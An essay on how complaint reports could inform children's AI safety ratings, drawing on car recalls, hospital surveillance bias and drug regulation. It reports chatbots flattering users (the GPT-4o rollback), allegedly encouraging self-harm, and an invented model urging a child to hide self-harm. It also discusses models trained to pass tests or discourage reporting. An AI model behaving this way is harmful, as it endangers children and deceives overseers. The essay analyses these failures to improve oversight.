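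American car safety has always relied on more than crash tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration awards new cars up to five stars based on crash and rollover tests. Its defects office collects complaints from owners, looks for patterns and opens investigations, some of which end in recalls. Manufacturers must also send the agency data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. Complaints do not lower a car's star rating. The agency's website lists each model's ratings, complaints, investigations and recalls separately.

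The Chevrolet Cobalt shows why the agency needs both crash tests and incident reports. Its ignition switch could slip out of position while someone was driving, which cut the engine and could disable the airbags. A standard crash test, with the switch in the right position, would not reveal this. Reports are of little use, however, unless the agency acts on them. Complaints and crash reports contained clues to the defect, but in 2007 the agency considered an investigation and decided against it. General Motors began recalling cars with the switch in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

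The Institute has adapted the car crash test to AI models, but nobody has yet set up an AI equivalent of the office that investigates car defects. California's Attorney General will take complaints about companion chatbots by 2028, but has no duty to look for patterns in them.

### The argument for scoring products by their reports

A simpler approach would be to lower a product's rating as reports about it accumulate. The argument for this has four premises:

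1. A safety rating should reflect how much a product harms children.
2. Families report some share of that harm.
3. A more harmful product will therefore attract more reports than a less harmful one.
4. If reports lower the rating, developers will protect their ratings by reducing harm.

The first two premises are sound. The third is true only if the products have similar numbers of child users and families report a similar share of the harm. Those shares could differ if, for example, App A has a report button in every chat while App B has a form that few people can find.

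| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Child users | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Children harmed per 10,000 users | 1 | 10 |
| Children harmed | 200 | 100 |
| Share reported | 40% | 1% |
| Reports | 80 | 1 |
| Reports per million users | 40 | 10 |

In a hypothetical comparison, a child is ten times as likely to be harmed by App B as by App A, yet App A has 80 times as many reports. Dividing by the number of users corrects for App A's larger size, but App A still looks four times as bad as App B because it makes reporting easier.

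The fourth premise fails because a developer can improve its score more easily by making harm harder to report than by reducing it. If App A's developer spent months on safety and halved the harm, its reports would fall from 80 to 40. If it instead removed the reporting button and the share of harms reported dropped to 4%, its reports would fall to 8, without any child being safer. Good safety features could also count against a product, since a parent might report a crisis they learned about only because a parental alert worked.

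### Hospitals that looked harder for blood clots

Hospitals have had this problem with blood clots after surgery. The US government published clot rates as a measure of hospital quality, but many clots cause no obvious symptoms, so hospitals that scan more patients find more of them. Researchers call this surveillance bias.

In *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) examined Medicare records for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into quarters by how often they scanned for clots.

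| Hospitals | Scans per 1,000 patients | Clots recorded per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter that scanned least | 32 | 5.0 |
| Quarter that scanned most | 167 | 13.5 |

Hospitals that scored higher on signs of quality, such as accreditation, gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those that scored lowest (95.5% of patients against 93.3%). Yet their rate of recorded clots, adjusted for differences in patients' risk, was also higher (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who chose the hospital with the fewest recorded clots might have chosen the one that checked for clots least often.

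The hospitals that scanned most recorded about 81 clots per 1,000 scans, compared with 156 at those that scanned least, as one would expect if the hospitals that scanned more were also scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot. Some hospitals may still have scanned more because their patients had more clots.

An operator that searches its logs, asks children about harm and reads every complaint tends to find more incidents, just as a hospital that scans often finds more disease. If ratings were based on these reports, the operator would get a worse rating for looking harder. Testing avoids much of this bias if one team examines every product equally thoroughly. The Institute only partly meets this condition, because it writes a custom plan for each product.

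### Using reports to choose and confirm tests

Reports can improve ratings without counting towards them, and their most promising use is to decide what testers examine next. Suppose 15 families report that a companion app told their children to keep conversations secret. The reporting system could send the Institute a summary of the behaviour, the children's ages and the model version, without names or full transcripts. Testers would then write new prompts based on the pattern. A false report would take up some of their time but would not lower any model's score.

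Surveillance bias could return at this stage, however. If testers examined only the products with the most reports, they would find the most faults in those products. They should run each new test on every comparable product, including those nobody has complained about. They should also set aside time for products with suspiciously few reports, since a companion app with a million child users and no reports probably has a poor reporting channel.

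A second rule would lower a score only when testers had reproduced the behaviour, for example by replaying the reported conversation. This would protect developers from forged transcripts and organised campaigns, and give them a failure they can study. It also fits the Institute's existing method, which takes reproducibility into account.

Raters may fail to reproduce a reported behaviour because it is rare, develops over months, or occurred on a version that the operator has since withdrawn. People may wrongly take that failure as proof that the behaviour never happened, so raters should publish the number of attempts and failures and mark unreproduced reports "unresolved". If an operator refuses to supply the version needed for the test, raters should lower its transparency score. Otherwise, operators could easily protect their ratings by withholding old versions.

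Raters should not base a model's rating on reproducing a single bad reply. Before testing, they would need to set a rate above which a severe failure counts as "infrequent" rather than "unlikely".

### Notices, reporting channels and expiry dates

A full reassessment takes weeks, and parents may need to know sooner. Raters could put a dated notice beside the rating, like a recall listed beside a car's safety rating, once investigators have used reports and other evidence, such as the operator's logs, to confirm a signal. A notice might state that investigators confirmed on 3 March that one version had told some 13- to 15-year-olds to hide conversations from their parents, and that the operator replaced it on 9 March. The notice would also record a fault that the operator fixed before testers could reproduce it.

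Notices could appear before anyone has confirmed the signal. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of possible safety problems identified from FAERS reports, with a warning that a listing does not mean the drug caused the problem. A parent glancing at a rating is more likely to miss that distinction than a pharmacist reading the FDA's list. Unconfirmed signals would be better on a separate page, except when the possible harm is severe enough to justify an immediate warning. Every notice will also prompt more reports, so analysts should record its date, as they would for a news story.

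If safety ratings also scored the reporting channel, operators would have an incentive to make it easy to find rather than hide it. The Institute already asks about incident reporting and feedback, but its published reasons for ChatGPT's transparency score do not mention how OpenAI handles reports from families. Testers could measure how an operator handles reports by filing some from teenagers' and parents' accounts. They could record how long it took to find the form, whether it accepted a suspicion without proof, whether the operator attached the model version, and whether a person replied. They would need to identify the test reports afterwards so that nobody counted them as real.

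An operator could build an excellent reporting form and ignore the reports it receives. Testers should therefore check whether the operator investigated them. The number of reports should never affect the score. Because the Institute does not average its scores, a good reporting channel could not make up for a severe harm. Raters could also refuse to rate any product better than Moderate if it had no working channel, which seems fair for products with many child users.

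Finally, a rating should lapse when the model version changes. The Youth AI Safety Institute has listed its Claude rating as last updated on 25 March 2026 and its Grok rating on 22 January. These dates help, but parents cannot tell from them whether the product has changed since.

Applied strictly, this rule would leave most chatbots unrated most of the time, because operators update them so often. It would also let operators erase bad ratings with trivial updates and discourage those with good ratings from releasing safety fixes. An Unacceptable rating should stand until testers examine the new version. A favourable rating should change to "not yet retested" after any substantial update. In the US, a car can similarly keep its star rating in the next model year if the manufacturer has not significantly changed the design.

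Raters could use a short automated test to decide which updates need a full assessment. The Institute plans to develop repeatable, automated tests, and its 201 crisis prompts would be a reasonable start. If a new version gave a crisis resource only 88% of the time, it would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the 95% threshold on that many prompts. Raters should keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train a model to pass the test without making it safer in other conversations. New reports would be a good source of replacements.

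## Using reports to get developers to fix problems

A poor safety rating puts pressure on a developer, but it does not identify what to change or show whether the change worked. Drug regulators can respond to a confirmed signal in several ways, some of which have deadlines.

### How regulators respond to a drug signal

The mildest response is usually a change to the label, the official information for doctors and patients, as happened with warfarin. For a more serious risk, the regulator may write to doctors or require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. It can also restrict who gets the drug. In the US, for example, patients who could become pregnant must have negative pregnancy tests before receiving isotretinoin, which causes birth defects. The strongest response is to suspend the drug or take it off the market.

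Regulators often follow one response with a stricter one. In 2013 the FDA required a boxed warning against giving the painkiller codeine to children after tonsil surgery, because some children's bodies turn it into morphine unusually fast, which can stop their breathing. A later search of reports from 1969 to 2015 found 64 cases of serious breathing problems in under-18s who had taken codeine, 24 of them fatal. In 2017 the agency ruled out codeine for pain or coughs in all children under 12.

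Most of the deadlines are for reporting to the regulator. A manufacturer in the US has 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and not already on the label. In the EU, the limit is 15 days for any serious reaction and 90 days for non-serious ones. US law also sets deadlines for changing a label. Once the FDA notifies a company of a new risk, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. Talks may last another 30 days, the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. The process can therefore take up to 90 days, or longer if the FDA extends the talks.

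An operator might replace a chatbot's model twice in 90 days. A system for children's AI products could keep the 15-day limit for full reports of serious harm, but require the operator to decide within about two days whether children need temporary protection.

| Response for an AI product | Nearest response for a drug | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system instructions | New directions for use | The model may not follow them in a long conversation |
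| Add a filter | A warning to stop treatment if a danger sign appears | It can miss reworded messages and block requests for help |
| Retrain the model | A new formulation | It can introduce new faults |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A return to the old formulation | The earlier version's faults come back |
| Restrict by age | A ban on use in children | Children can give a false age |
| Withdraw the product | Withdrawal from the market | Users lose it suddenly and may choose something worse |

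The comparison is loose, because most responses to drug safety problems change how people use a medicine rather than the medicine itself. An AI operator can change its product for every user within hours. That makes it easier to protect children quickly, but a bad fix could also harm many of them.

### Corrective and preventive action

Medical device manufacturers handle faults through a process called corrective and preventive action. They find the cause, fix it, check that the fix works without creating a new danger, and look for the same fault elsewhere.

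The process distinguishes corrections, corrective actions and preventive actions. If a companion app sends a child a cruel message, deleting the message is a correction. Changing whatever led the model to write it, such as an instruction, is a corrective action. A preventive action deals with a cause before it does harm, for example by changing the same instruction in the company's homework app. A company that only makes corrections can close every complaint and keep getting new ones about the same problem.

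### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal data that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

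OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

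User feedback therefore helped cause the fault as well as reveal it. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer, and a lonely child may like a harmful one. Developers should also avoid training a model simply to get fewer reports, since it could learn to discourage children from reporting.

OpenAI completed much of the four-step process. It identified a probable cause, restored the old version, began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks, and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems such as deception. However, its account doesn't include measurements of sycophancy before and after the rollback, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rollback reduced it.

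This fault was unusually easy to notice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many could compare the new version with the one they had used days earlier. One screenshot was enough to show the problem. Dai and colleagues note that some users wrote absurd prompts to demonstrate it, and the results were often funny enough to spread.

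Slower harms have no sudden start and may not show in any single message. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts which found that after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, people wrote much more about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support. Analysts could have spotted this trend almost as it happened. But a year later, OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of use had not been a primary focus.

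The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death suggests that the company may have missed a problem that predated the update. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the conversations his family complains about took place on earlier versions. If the family's allegations are true, rolling back the update could not have fixed the problem. The company responded to the complaints about flattery within days, whereas the family sued in August, four months after his death.

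### Character.AI's restriction on under-18s

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. She alleged that its chatbots had encouraged him to harm himself. Other families sued later. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually reduce the limit.

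The change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said it made the decision because of news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. Families' accounts therefore contributed to the decision, but many reached the company through courts and newspapers.

The announcement came a year after the first lawsuit and 20 months after the boy's death. The mother of the 11-year-old in the AI Incident Database had reportedly contacted the company ten months earlier. Character.AI needed only four weeks once it decided to act. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said he had not seen another company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

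#### Whether it kept children out

No published figures seem to compare harm to children before and after the restriction, and it is unclear how many children it kept out. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in January, alleges that children could still reach open-ended chats by entering a false birth date, and that Stories, a feature still open to minors, depicted violence and explicit and romantic relationships. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, also describes weak age checks, though its evidence that children still get in is anecdotal.

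Checks may have improved since. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the company had relied mainly on users to state their own age but introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026.

If children moved to accounts registered to adults, reports from teenagers' accounts could drop to zero while the harm continued. To find out whether the problem had been fixed, investigators would need to survey children about which apps they still use.

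#### The effect on children who lost access

Some teenagers describe the restriction as a loss. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health and that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Some users supported stronger protection but wanted it to limit sexual content without removing emotional and creative support, and they wanted time to adjust.

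*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of distress after companies changed or closed AI companions. The researchers compiled 30 such events, half of which happened for safety or legal reasons. For 19 of the events, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used software to classify the language and three unrelated Reddit communities to account for wider trends.

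After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, though the 95% interval for suicidal thoughts just includes no change. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, that rise would bring the share to about 1.11%. The rise was larger when a company removed something users relied on to sustain the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, but this difference tended to shrink over the following days.

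These results are a reason for caution, but they do not show that the restriction on under-18s harmed children. Character.AI's restriction is among the 30 events, but the paper gives no separate estimate for it. Reddit users are not a sample of children, and the researchers mostly chose events that had already provoked complaints. When a suicide had prompted a change, the software could also have counted posts about that suicide as expressions of suicidal thoughts.

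Only eight of the 30 companies' changes came with practical help for users, and 20 came without adequate notice. Character.AI gave four weeks' notice and gradually lowered its time limit, which was better than a sudden cut-off. An operator could also let children save their conversations and direct those who relied on the app to a person who can help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) studied how users experience losing a chatbot and found that no major platform had deliberately designed for that loss.

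#### Whether the restriction will last

The restriction may not survive the company's sale. Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said the company planned to close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. The winning bidder has promised to maintain its safety standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.

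A promise of this kind is weak protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that companies can quietly drop voluntary safety measures that no longer suit the business. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the standard contract for bidders in the sale left out all nine conditions the states had set. A court approving such a sale could require the buyer to keep the age restriction until an independent body agreed to change it.

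### The 2004 warning on antidepressants

Even a well-founded response can have harmful effects. In October 2004 the FDA told manufacturers of antidepressants to add a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. The agency had combined data from 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide. Because the trials assigned treatment at random, differences in the severity of patients' depression could not easily explain the higher rate among those taking antidepressants.

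The warning advised doctors to weigh this risk against the need for treatment and to watch new patients closely. It did not tell them to stop prescribing, but prescriptions for young people fell. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) linked a drop of about 22% to a 14% rise in youth suicide in the US between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that most of the fall in prescriptions came after that rise.

Lu and colleagues (2014) examined records from 11 US health plans and found that, in the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below its earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs were about 22% above theirs. Suicides did not change detectably. The researchers used the poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts, but critics objected that the count included accidents and missed many attempts, and that other national data showed no similar rise.

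A review by Soumerai and colleagues (2024) concluded from the stronger studies that the warnings reduced diagnosis and treatment of depression and increased suicides. It found no sign that doctors monitored patients more closely, which the FDA had wanted. Soumerai also worked on the 2014 study. This evidence mostly compares trends before and after the warnings, when much else in teenagers' lives was changing. The fall in treatment is well established, but whether it led to more suicides is still disputed.

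The FDA had good evidence of a risk and reason to tell doctors about it, but a warning should come with a plan to measure what people do in response. Before restricting a chatbot, a regulator or operator should decide how to find out whether children get help elsewhere, stop seeking help, or move to an app with fewer safeguards. For example, a filter that ended every conversation about suicide would reduce harmful replies, but it might also leave a child with nobody to talk to.

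### Two systems that pass complaints to companies

Two US agencies already forward consumers' complaints to the companies involved and publish many of them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles complaints about products such as loans and credit cards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission runs SaferProducts.gov, which covers household products, including toys.

| | Consumer finance database | SaferProducts.gov |
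|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Customers, or people acting for them | Consumers, health professionals, childcare providers and public agencies |
| What they report | A problem with a financial product or service | An injury, or a risk of one |
| Company's reply | Required, normally within 15 days and at most 60 | Optional |
| Publication | After the company confirms the customer relationship, or after 15 days | Normally 10 business days after the agency sends it to the company |
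| If the company disputes the report | The complaint stays, and the company can add that it disputes the facts | The agency can correct or withhold the report if it finds a material inaccuracy |

The finance bureau does not decide whether the customer or the company is right. This keeps the process quick and prevents a company from removing a complaint by disputing it, but readers cannot tell a false complaint from a true one that the company denies. The company can also meet its duty to reply by sending a letter of explanation that changes nothing for other customers.

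SaferProducts.gov gives companies more power to challenge a report. If a company claims that a report is materially inaccurate, the agency can delay publication for five more business days while it decides. If it has not decided by then, it publishes the report and can correct or remove it later. Some companies have gone to court instead. In 2012 a manufacturer sued anonymously, arguing that a report linking its product to an infant's death was misleading, and a federal judge blocked the report's publication.

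For children's AI products, the best arrangement would combine the finance system's compulsory reply with the wider scope of SaferProducts.gov. Teachers and doctors should be able to report, and so should anyone who has seen a hazard, even if it caused no injury. Requiring proof of a customer relationship would exclude a child who used a parent's account. The compulsory reply, which California's SB 1119 does not require, should state what the operator tested, found and changed.

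Neither system's approach to publication suits children, so the collecting body should publish coded counts alongside the operator's response. It should remove a disputed report from the count only if independent staff confirm that the transcript is false. If the operator disputes only what caused the harm, the body should keep the report and attach the objection.

### One report from arrival to closure

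Suppose a father reports on a Monday that a companion app told his 13-year-old daughter, Nina, not to tell her school counsellor that she had been hurting herself. Nina and the figures that follow are invented.

A member of the operator's staff reads the report that day and marks it serious, although Nina did not need hospital care. They ask the father whether she is safe now, give him contacts for crisis support, and preserve the conversation and the model version. They also send the report to the outside body that collects such reports. They do all this without waiting for proof that the app caused her self-harm.

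On Tuesday, engineers replay the conversation 300 times on the version of the chatbot Nina used. In 24 of the replies (8%), it discourages her from telling an adult. The previous version does so in three (1%). The operator moves all teenagers' accounts back to the previous version that evening. This is temporary, because 1% is still too high.

The engineers then look for the cause by undoing the update's changes one at a time. When they remove a new instruction to "always take the user's side", the rate on the new version falls from 8% to 1%. The operator can therefore fix most of the problem by deleting the instruction, but the remaining 1% comes from the model itself, so the developer has to retrain it.

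Meanwhile, testers write 200 new conversations for the developer's evaluation suite, the set of tests that every new version must pass. They vary the child's age, the wording and the secret, so the model cannot pass just by handling Nina's conversation correctly. In some, a parent is hurting the child, and a good reply suggests a different trusted adult. Others involve harmless secrets, such as a surprise party, to check that the model has not started treating every secret as an emergency. The testers hide half of the conversations from the people who train the model.

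The retrained model passes the suite and gives no harmful replies in 600 replays of Nina's conversation. By the rule of three, the true rate for that conversation could still be as high as 0.5%. The operator therefore releases the model to 5% of teenagers' accounts first and has reviewers read a sample of conversations about self-harm, with names removed. They look for harmful replies and refusals to talk. After a week without problems, the operator releases the new version to everyone.

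How long the operator should watch for new reports depends on how many it was getting before. If it had been getting a steady six reports of this behaviour a month and nothing had changed, the chance of getting none in a month would be e⁻⁶, about 0.2%. If it had been getting only one a month, the chance would be e⁻¹, about 37%, so a month without reports would be weak evidence that the fix had worked. A useful minimum is the time it would previously have taken to get three reports on average, because the chance of getting none in that time is e⁻³, about 5%. That is two weeks in the first case and three months in the second, plus time for late reports to arrive. Staff should also keep sampling conversations, since publicity about the fix could lead families to stop reporting.

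The operator also finds the "user's side" instruction in its homework app and removes it. The developer tells other companies that use the same model about the 1% fault, because their products may have it too.

Nina's father receives a final reply in plain language. It confirms that the app sent the message, explains what the operator changed and when, and tells him how to ask the outside body to review the case. It makes no claim about whether the app made Nina's self-harm worse. Staff close the case after the monitoring period ends and the father has received the reply, but the 200 conversations stay in the evaluation suite. If a later version fails on them, the developer holds back its release and staff reopen the case.
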